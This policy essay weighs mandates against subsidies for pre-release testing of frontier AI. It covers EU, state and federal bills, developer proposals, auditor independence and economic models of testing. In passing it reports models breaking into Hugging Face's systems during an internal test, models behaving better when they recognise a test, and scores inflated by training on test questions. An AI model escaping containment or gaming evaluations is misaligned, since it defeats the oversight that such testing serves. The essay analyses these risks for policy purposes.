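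The July bill also gives evaluators a reason to test thoroughly. An evaluator loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. It also loses the licence if its methods become obsolete. Where disasters are rare, though, a poor evaluator could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed.

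Under a government approval system, officials judge each model individually, so they can weigh benchmarks, red-team reports and the developer's safeguards together instead of applying one formula to every case. They need skilled staff, access to the model and a rule for inconclusive evidence. With such evidence, a model stays off the market if the developer needs permission to release it, but can be released if officials must show that it is dangerous before blocking it. This default could matter more than the choice of test. Under an approval system, officials would have decided whether developers could release the 2025 models whose biological-weapons results were inconclusive.

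### Which laws require a test

Few of the laws and bills on frontier AI directly require testing. The table shows the status of the main ones in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Duty to test | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025 | Yes, by the developer | Yes, the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only to publish a plan and follow it | No |
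| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No, only to publish a plan and follow it | No |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, revised in November | A published plan, plus outside assessment of the largest developers | Yes, in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from December | Yes, with independent verifiers | Yes, release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft from December | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes, the Commerce Secretary |

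The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the clearest duty to test of any law in force. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act doesn't name a protocol, so what counts as an adequate test will change as the field does.

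The EU's code of practice for these models, published in 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its legal duties. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Of the three disagreements described in the first section, the code largely settles which risks to cover and gives some guidance on how to measure them, but each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and therefore what result should stop a release.

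American states have asked for less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments.

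SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary test into a compulsory one. If a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons evaluation before every release, skipping the evaluation breaks the law, but a developer that promises only to consider biological risks has little to violate. Because specific promises carry more legal risk, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague. Publishing the frameworks counteracts this incentive, since customers and journalists can compare them.

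The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with an outcome rule, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, so New York ended up with a process mandate. The law doesn't require any particular test or define a passing result.

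The federal bills go further. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI. By December 2026, attention had moved to three newer proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

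FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. In the July version, large developers must publish and follow a framework much like California's, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The very largest must also undergo an assessment by a licensed evaluator, which covers whether the framework is adequate. Only this assessment could catch a developer that follows an inadequate framework. The regulator would set minimum requirements for both frameworks and assessments, so it could add specific tests later. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but as Hashim and colleagues note, it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

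Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations check the model. Officials could rely on these organisations for technical work but would have to make the final decision themselves.

House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, the only Republican among them, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety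 standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

Testing before internal use is an important addition, because a rule about releases can't prevent harm from a model that the developer is still using in-house. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test. The rule would need careful wording, however, because evaluators have to run a model to test it, and the evaluation itself may be dangerous.

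The SAFE AI Act relies more than the other two on methods that officials would have to develop. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, which they consider far too long given the pace of AI. A shorter deadline would give the regulator less time to find out which tests work. The emergency powers partly address this problem, since officials can act on evidence of serious danger without first settling on a standard test.

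### What the developers ask for

In September 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, also asked Congress to pass national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists the requests, including common protocols for testing and independent assessment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and alignment evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and standards for auditors.

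A company can want mandatory testing for good commercial reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month after its own alignment tests, and bore the delay alone. A mandate would have required its rivals to test too, though the pass mark might have differed from OpenAI's. A developer that already tests heavily has the most to gain from such a law, because the law adds little to its costs and a lot to those of a less careful competitor. The developer may also be sincerely concerned about safety, and the request alone isn't enough to tell which motive is stronger.

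Anthropic drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that, under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that found a sufficiently grave risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release.

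The threshold for stopping a model would be high. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes it as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control.

The rule on payment may not be enough to keep evaluators independent. Even a flat fee agreed in advance gives an evaluator a reason to please a developer that can hire someone else next year. The risk is greater because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department might never set standards for them, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.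 FRONTIER's licences partly protect against this, because an evaluator that passes bad models can lose its business.

The 72-hour limit also has a gap, since the clock starts only when the evaluator finishes the assessment. An evaluator that found something alarming on the second day of a six-week assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Requiring evaluators to report grave dangers immediately would close the gap, though it would produce more false alarms.

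Hashim's other main objection concerns the court. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from allowing the release. One reason to involve a judge is that officials could otherwise use a blocking power to punish a company they disliked. But the government would have to prove its case, so when experts disagree about what a test shows, it would often lose and the release would go ahead.

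The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, whereas none of the three federal proposals now overrides stronger state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Do mandates favour large companies?

Stanciuc raises the familiar suspicion that a company asking for regulation, as OpenAI has, usually wants a kind that suits companies with plenty of resources. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. If the smaller company has to leave the market, the larger one gains customers without having made anything safer.

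The usual reply is that the rules don't apply to small companies. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Congressman Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not startups. The July House text largely supports his claim. A developer must publish a framework and hire an annual auditor only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An assessment by a licensed evaluator is required only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, a $10 million programme is a minor expense. Smaller developers of frontier models would still have to publish a report on each new model, but that costs far less.

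This answers the objection fairly well for startups, but it weakens the argument that a mandate reaches the developer least inclined to test. The July bill applies only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold. It would not require a framework or an audit from a company that had spent $8 billion on AI and sold almost nothing, however capable the company's models were. Such a company might also have fewer customers to disappoint and less of a reputation to protect, and so less reason to test voluntarily.

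The threshold for computing power could cause a similar problem. The bill counts a model as frontier only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and requires the regulator to consider improvements in efficiency when reviewing that number. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same dangerous capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But under the July text, the regulator can only raise it. Raising it would exempt developers whose larger models had become ordinary and harmless, but it would not bring in a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

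Legislators could instead base the duties on what a model can do, as OpenAI's call for "capability-based" regulation implies. But someone would then have to test a model to learn whether the law required its developer to test it. A short, cheap screening test for every developer above a modest size might be a workable compromise if it rarely missed a dangerous model.

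## The case for developing the tests first

Screening tests, and the tests behind a safety certificate or a ban on release, would have to work before a law could rely on them. One response is to postpone both the subsidy and the mandate. The government would first reach voluntary agreements for access to models, accredit outside evaluators, and pay public laboratories to develop tests. It would write binding rules only once it knew what a good test was. The parts of this programme come from different groups, mainly trade associations that consider regulation premature and researchers who want public funding for evaluation.

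### How a poor test could stick

If a law requires a particular test, developers build it into their release schedules, evaluators train staff to run it, and officials learn to judge models by it. All of them have a reason to keep it. A subsidy can have the same effect, since companies that earn money from a test will lobby for the payments to continue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, warns that standards traditionally take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this is why regulators have avoided prescribing how to evaluate models.

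The 2025 paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes a hypothetical rule that developers must add protections if their models score highly on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. If legislators set the threshold at 50% and every new model later scores 90%, the rule won't distinguish the most dangerous models from the rest. Amending it may take longer than the models took to exceed the threshold.

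A poor test can also reassure people too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that the required test passes every safe model but misses 70% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before testing. If the test missed only 5% of dangerous models, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. Officials who don't know how many dangerous models the test misses can't tell these cases apart, and may become less cautious in either one.

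### One test for every developer

The other main argument is that developers can share a publicly funded test. If five developers each spend $20 million on their own test for biological risk, they spend $100 million and get five results that nobody can compare. A public laboratory could spend $50 million on one better test and give it to all of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they fund other scientific measurement, and protect the laboratories by law from the companies whose models they test. It also recommends programmes to recruit and pay expert evaluators, whose work may be worth more to society than the market pays for it.

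A laboratory can share a test without publishing all of it. It might publish the method and error rate but keep the questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions, and detailed questions about weapons could help someone build one. Outsiders would then have to trust the laboratory more.

Public funding would also make testers less dependent on developers. Frontier companies now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An article on the California State Senate's *In The News* page reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the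 attack. A public laboratory could cover its own costs, but one such investigation would take at least 4% of what Congress allotted to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for 2026.

### The federal testing agreements

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the United States has to such a laboratory. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test the companies' models both before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots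 toward safety* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, giving it arrangements with five major developers.

This is an achievement for the voluntary approach, because few outside researchers can work with an unreleased model that has no safeguards. It is harder to say how much the agreements have improved testing. A count of evaluations doesn't show how often they found something dangerous or led a developer to change a model. CAISI also can't freely share methods it develops in classified settings.

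Developing a reliable test also takes steady support, which CAISI hasn't always had. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and was expected to refocus it on speeding up AI. According to Axios, the director who announced the agreements had recently replaced someone who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

In August the White House completed a broader voluntary framework, under which developers would submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials declined to publish it. Keeping the framework secret gives up much of the benefit of developing tests in public. Fortune found two days later that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit them. Some people worried that customers would switch to closed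 models that seemed to have government approval.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. The executive order behind it rules out a compulsory licence, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a review.

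### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
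- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

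The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

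*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The timetable also sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited it. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls. That could help if the auditors get a say in the standards. But each company sets its own standards, so the six companies could pass audits that measure different things.

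A shared standards body might solve this problem. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

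### California's rules for evaluators

California has started by regulating evaluators, through two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to use an evaluator.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must keep its criteria up to date. The law states that no one has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or deploy a model.

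AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered" audit, and they must avoid conflicts of interest, such as negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore complete one by confirming that a developer followed its published safety plan, without testing a model.

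Developers may still feel some pressure to use these auditors. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system underwent an audit under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A cautious developer might buy an audit for that reason alone. Illinois's governor signed a more direct law in July, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

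### The objection that standards are premature

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, thought even California's approach came too early. In August BSA (2026) complained that the two bills "put the cart before the horse", because national and international bodies were still writing standards and California would add a separate regime. In its letter to SB 813's author, BSA argues that a state designation could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has matured, and that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. It would rather have companies run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments, which it considers better established.

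The worry about favouring a method is reasonable, since customers and courts may take a state designation as a sign of quality. But BSA also complains that SB 813 has no real criteria for judging whether a verifier's methods are sound, and stricter criteria would favour some methods even more strongly. The law as signed mostly leaves the choice of method to the evaluators, which reduces the risk of lock-in but makes the designation less informative.

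BSA's preferred order could also leave legislators and auditing firms waiting for each other. Legislators hesitate to require audits when there are few competent auditors, and few firms will train auditors when nobody has to buy an audit. In a letter about the earlier version of AB 1405, BSA (2025) objected that AI auditing lacked standards, professional rules and resources, and might still lack them in 2027. Legislators later moved the start date to 2029, which gives the field two more years to develop. Impact assessments avoid the shortage of auditors only because companies write their own.

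Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported both bills, so it disagreed with BSA, its own trade association. BSA did get part of what it wanted. Amendments on 24 August removed a proposed state commission and the provisions for California to develop safety standards, though the state will still accredit testers.

### What waiting costs

The main objection to developing tests first is that voluntary testing may not last until the tests are ready. Competitive pressure can cut it short, as it reportedly did with OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o.

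A company can also weaken a promise without openly breaking it. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Nine weeks later OpenAI signed up four organisations for a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the weaker commitments in the White House accord. Mowshowitz hopes it will lead to fuller access, and it may, but the outside evaluators can't insist on that access.

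Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long the law would keep a poor test after a better one is ready. Suppose a rough test available now would prevent 30% of the harm from dangerous models, and a good test ready in three years would prevent 80%. If the potential harm is the same every year and there is no voluntary testing, requiring the rough test now prevents harm equal to 90% of one year's total over the three years. If the law then keeps the rough test, each year that the good test goes unused allows 50% of a year's harm that it would have prevented. Requiring the rough test now therefore does more good than waiting unless the law keeps it for more than about 22 months after the good test is ready.

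If voluntary testing would prevent 20% of the harm anyway, the early rule adds only 10 percentage points a year, and the break-even point falls to about seven months. So the case for waiting is much stronger if developers keep their promises to test. It is also stronger if models become more dangerous each year, since more harm is at stake once the good test exists. A law that let a regulator replace the test quickly would weaken the case for waiting.

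The calculation also assumes that the good test will arrive. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If so, the good test could always be three years away. Developers also have a reason to prolong disagreement about the method if they expect strict rules once everyone agrees on one.

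### Paying for methods, then requiring them

A government could avoid an open-ended wait by setting out a plan in advance to pay for testing methods now and require their use later. Arbel makes a similar case in claiming that incentives prepare the ground for rules, and the SAFE AI Act applies the same idea within one bill through its 18-month delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to a detailed version. It would rely at first on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, while companies and philanthropists paid for public research into how many good auditors there are. Legislators could then design mandates around a realistic estimate of how many audits of a given quality the field could supply.

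The paper also suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This is meant to check the auditors, but it could also help show whether a method is ready to be required by law. If two competent teams examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, the result under a mandate would depend on which team the developer hired. Agreement would be encouraging but not sufficient, since both teams could make the same mistake.

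Other governments have not always developed tests before requiring them. The EU already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, yet the European Commission has only committed to funding its own evaluation capacity by 2027, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The EU's standards for high-risk AI systems were also unfinished when *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) appeared. Singapore proposes a baseline set of required tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. Most governments in the *Mapping* survey still rely on developers to assess themselves. Of the 136 provisions it examined, 90 allow self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

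The sequence would probably have to run separately for each risk, because testing methods are further along for some risks than for others. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* observes that there is currently no consensus on any biosecurity evaluation, so a strict rule of developing methods first would leave biological weapons, one of the gravest risks, until late. A government could meanwhile require developers to test for that risk by any method they can document and defend, but that would already be a process mandate.

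## What economic theory predicts when a test cannot be specified

When a law requires a test that nobody has validated, developers may have to pay for one that doesn't work. Under a subsidy, developers may ignore even a good test. A small example with invented numbers shows how much both problems depend on the quality of the test.

### A test worth $10 million

A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. A $4 million test would catch the fault half the time, and the developer would then fix it, so the test is worth $10 million to society. But the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm. The test is worth only $1 million to the developer, so it releases the model untested.

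A 25% tax credit lowers the cost of the test to $3 million, but the test is worth only $1 million to the developer, so the developer still won't run it. The credit would have to be at least 75% to change that. A mandate secures the test straight away and leaves society $6 million better off.

If the test catches only one fault in ten, it is worth $2 million to society but still costs $4 million, so a mandate wastes $2 million. A 75% credit wastes nothing, because the developer won't pay its $1 million share for a test worth $200,000 to it. The table adds a mid-quality test and a larger credit.

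| Faults caught | Value to society | Value to developer | Tests with a 75% credit? | Tests with a 90% credit? | Net effect of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $1 million | Just | Yes | Gains $6 million |
| 30% | $6 million | $600,000 | No | Yes | Gains $2 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | No | No | Wastes $2 million |

Under the 90% credit, the developer makes all three decisions correctly. Because 90% of the harm falls on other people, the developer receives a tenth of the benefit of a test, and the credit leaves it paying a tenth of the cost. A test is therefore worthwhile for the developer exactly when it is worthwhile for society. To set this rate, the government has to know how much of the harm falls on outsiders, but not how good the test is. In principle, this is an advantage of credits when methods are in dispute.

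In practice the advantage is smaller. The developer can reject bad tests only if it can recognise them, and frontier developers often don't know how much their own tests miss. The credit also doesn't reduce the cost of delay. At 90%, it is far above the 25% that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, and it would give a company a strong reason to describe ordinary work as testing.

A regulator can also justify a mandate without knowing exactly how well the test works. If the test is equally likely to catch half the faults or a tenth of them, requiring it gains $2 million on average. The mandate is worthwhile as long as the chance that the test catches half is above 25%. Finding out which is true before imposing the rule would raise the average gain to $3 million, so the research would be worth $1 million for every model the rule later covered, or tens of millions over dozens of releases.

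### Prices against quantities

Economists would call the credit a price instrument and the mandate a quantity instrument. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when each does better. If the government knew every cost and benefit, the choice wouldn't matter, because some payment would produce the amount of testing it wanted. The choice matters when the government is unsure of the costs, because a fixed payment then leaves the amount of testing uncertain, while a fixed requirement leaves the cost uncertain.

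A regulator might want ten weeks of testing before a release and expect the tenth week to cost the developer $1 million and be worth $1 million. The true cost could be $200,000 higher or lower, and each week costs $100,000 more than the one before. If the government pays $1 million a week, the developer will test for twelve weeks if costs are low and eight if they are high.

Whether that flexibility helps depends on how much each extra week of testing is worth. If every week is worth about $1 million, it makes sense to test more when testing is cheap, and the payment does better than a ten-week requirement by $200,000 on average. If instead each further week is worth $400,000 less than the one before, stopping at eight weeks misses a lot and continuing to twelve adds little, so the payment does worse than the requirement by $600,000 on average.

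Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity gives both results:

Δ = *σ*² × (*C*″ + *B*″) / (2 × *C*″²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of an extra week of testing. *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises, and *B*″ is how quickly the value of an extra week changes, which is negative when the value falls. The payment is better when Δ is positive, so the requirement is better when the value of an extra week falls faster than its cost rises.

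Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price could bring too few flights, which would be disastrous, or far too many, so it is better to order the right number. Some AI testing resembles the rescue. An evaluation that needs 3,000 attempts to rule out a rare failure is of little use if it stops at 500. Open-ended red-teaming is closer to a case where a price works better, if each week is about as likely as the last to turn up something new.

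To apply the formula, a government would need at least a rough idea of how the value of testing changes with the amount done, and nobody has measured this for frontier models. Paying developers to test and letting them decide how much to do would not avoid the problem. Weitzman rejects the general argument that prices need less information, because setting the right price takes exactly the same information as setting the right quantity.

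Some of his extensions favour a mandate for frontier AI. If the most capable models are both the hardest to test and the most dangerous, a developer on a fixed payment will test less when testing matters most. Payments also work better with many independent producers, because those with low costs can do more of the work. But there are only about five frontier companies, and extra testing of one company's model does little for the safety of another's.

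A more basic problem is that the formula treats testing as a measurable quantity. Weitzman notes that prices may be at a disadvantage when an activity is hard to measure but easy to check against a standard. Officials can't record how much pollutant seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an official could confirm that a developer ran a named evaluation more easily than measure how much useful testing it did, but someone would first have to specify an evaluation worth running.

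Weitzman also points out that it matters who sets each instrument. In his example, an agency sets the price and the legislature sets the quantity, which makes the price more flexible but perhaps easier for special interests to influence. The roles would probably be reversed for AI testing, with Congress fixing the rate of a credit and a regulator filling in the detail of a mandate. The mandate would then be easier to correct when a test proves bad, but also easier for developers to weaken quietly.

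### When developers are more optimistic than the public

The 90% credit worked because the developer agreed that its model had a 2% chance of causing harm. If the developer puts the chance at 0.2%, even the good test is worth only $100,000 to it, and the credit would have to reach 97.5%. The government can't observe what a developer believes, so it can't set the rate to match. It could pay the whole cost of testing, but then the developer would have no financial reason to turn down a useless test.

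*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its system to everyone or beta test it on a limited group of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal whether the system harms people who don't use it, but it also does more harm if the system is dangerous. In the second period, the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it. The developer in the model is at least as optimistic about the harm as society is.

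One way to change the developer's decision is to tax the harm its system actually does. In the model, this works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk, but it fails when the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a developer expects $10 million of profit from a release, and the public expects $20 million of harm. If the developer thinks the risk is a tenth as large, it expects to pay only $2 million in tax, so it releases the system.

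The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects in advance. A tax of $20 million would stop this release whatever the developer believed. But before the release decision, an optimistic developer wants to try the system on too many people, because it thinks the trial will probably bring good news and a profitable launch. To correct for this, the tax has to depend on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asks, the developer will understate its optimism to pay less.

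Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids the problem. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial, looks at the results, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a bigger trial than the cap allows and so enrolls the maximum number of users.

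For example, a system might bring $50 million of benefits if everyone could use it but have a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Releasing it straight away would lose $50 million on average. A trial with 1% of the users would bring $500,000 of benefits and $1 million of expected harm, a net cost of $500,000. If the trial shows whether the system is dangerous, the regulator can approve it in the 90% of cases where it is safe, which is worth $45 million on average.

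The model compares the two-stage rule with charges on harm, not with credits for testing, so it supports mandates less strongly than it seems to. Guerreiro and colleagues mention in a footnote that a large enough subsidy to developers that choose exactly the right size of trial would work as well as the rule. The government would need to know the right size to design either the subsidy or the mandate.

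The "mandatory" test also limits the number of users rather than requiring a minimum amount of effort. The model leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial, so it cannot represent a developer that refuses to spend $4 million on a test. The model supports staged release with official approval more directly than it supports compulsory laboratory evaluations.

The other important limit is the model's assumption that testing is never misleading. A trial either produces a public signal about the harm or produces nothing, and everyone knows which has happened, though some uncertainty can remain. If the trial instead missed 70% of dangerous systems, like the poor test in the previous section, a system that passed would still have about a 7% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from releasing it would be about $72 million, against benefits of $50 million. A regulator that knew the error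 rate would withhold every system, making the trial pointless, while one that took a pass as proof of safety would release systems at an average net loss of more than $20 million each.

Trials with real customers have one advantage over staged tests, since a model is less likely to recognise them as tests and behave better than usual. But a small group of invited users probably won't include the rare person who wants to build a weapon.

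### How the two-stage model changed between 2025 and 2026

The central result, the two-stage rule, already appeared in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), but that version assumed that the developer always suffers from the harm as much as one ordinary household does. It also counted red-teaming as "beta testing". The 2026 version leaves out red-teaming for simplicity, which makes it somewhat less relevant to the tests that most AI laws address.

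The newer version lets the developer's exposure to the harm vary. A developer with no exposure never holds a trial voluntarily, and releases to everyone as long as customers will pay. The paper's new example of a voluntary trial is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks. The paper's economic model implies that Anthropic thought it had something to lose from a harmful release. A rule would matter more for a developer that didn't think so.

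The 2026 version also covers releases that nobody can reverse. A trial release then has no value, because the harm continues whatever the trial reveals, and the best rule is to allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. Open-weight models are the obvious case, since a developer can't recall downloaded copies. Testing them before release would still be useful, but the economic model doesn't include it.

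According to the newer version, making developers pay for actual damage works well if they know much more about the risks than the regulator, roughly agree with it about how serious those risks are, and can't avoid paying. Courts would also have to be able to trace the damage to a particular model. Frontier AI meets the first of these conditions better than the others. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer can pay, and both versions find that capping payments weakens charges on actual harm but not the two-stage rule.

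### The testing that nobody can count

A benchmark run produces a score and a log. A researcher who spends a week trying odd things on a model may end up with only a hunch, even though that hunch could lead to a major discovery. A government that rewards or requires testing will find benchmark runs much easier to count than this kind of exploration.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses the general problem. Its leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could make teachers work harder on the basic skills in the test but could also lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. AI developers do something similar, sometimes by accident, when they train a model on published test questions.

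The effect can be large even when nobody cheats. Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week. An hour of benchmark testing prevents $2,000 of harm, and an hour of open-ended probing prevents $5,000. The team splits its time evenly, partly because benchmark scores are useful for marketing, and so prevents $350,000 of harm a week. A new rule then counts only benchmark hours, so the team moves to 80 hours of benchmarks and 20 of probing. It now prevents $260,000 of harm a week, about a quarter less than before, even though the testing hours counted under the rule have risen by 60%.

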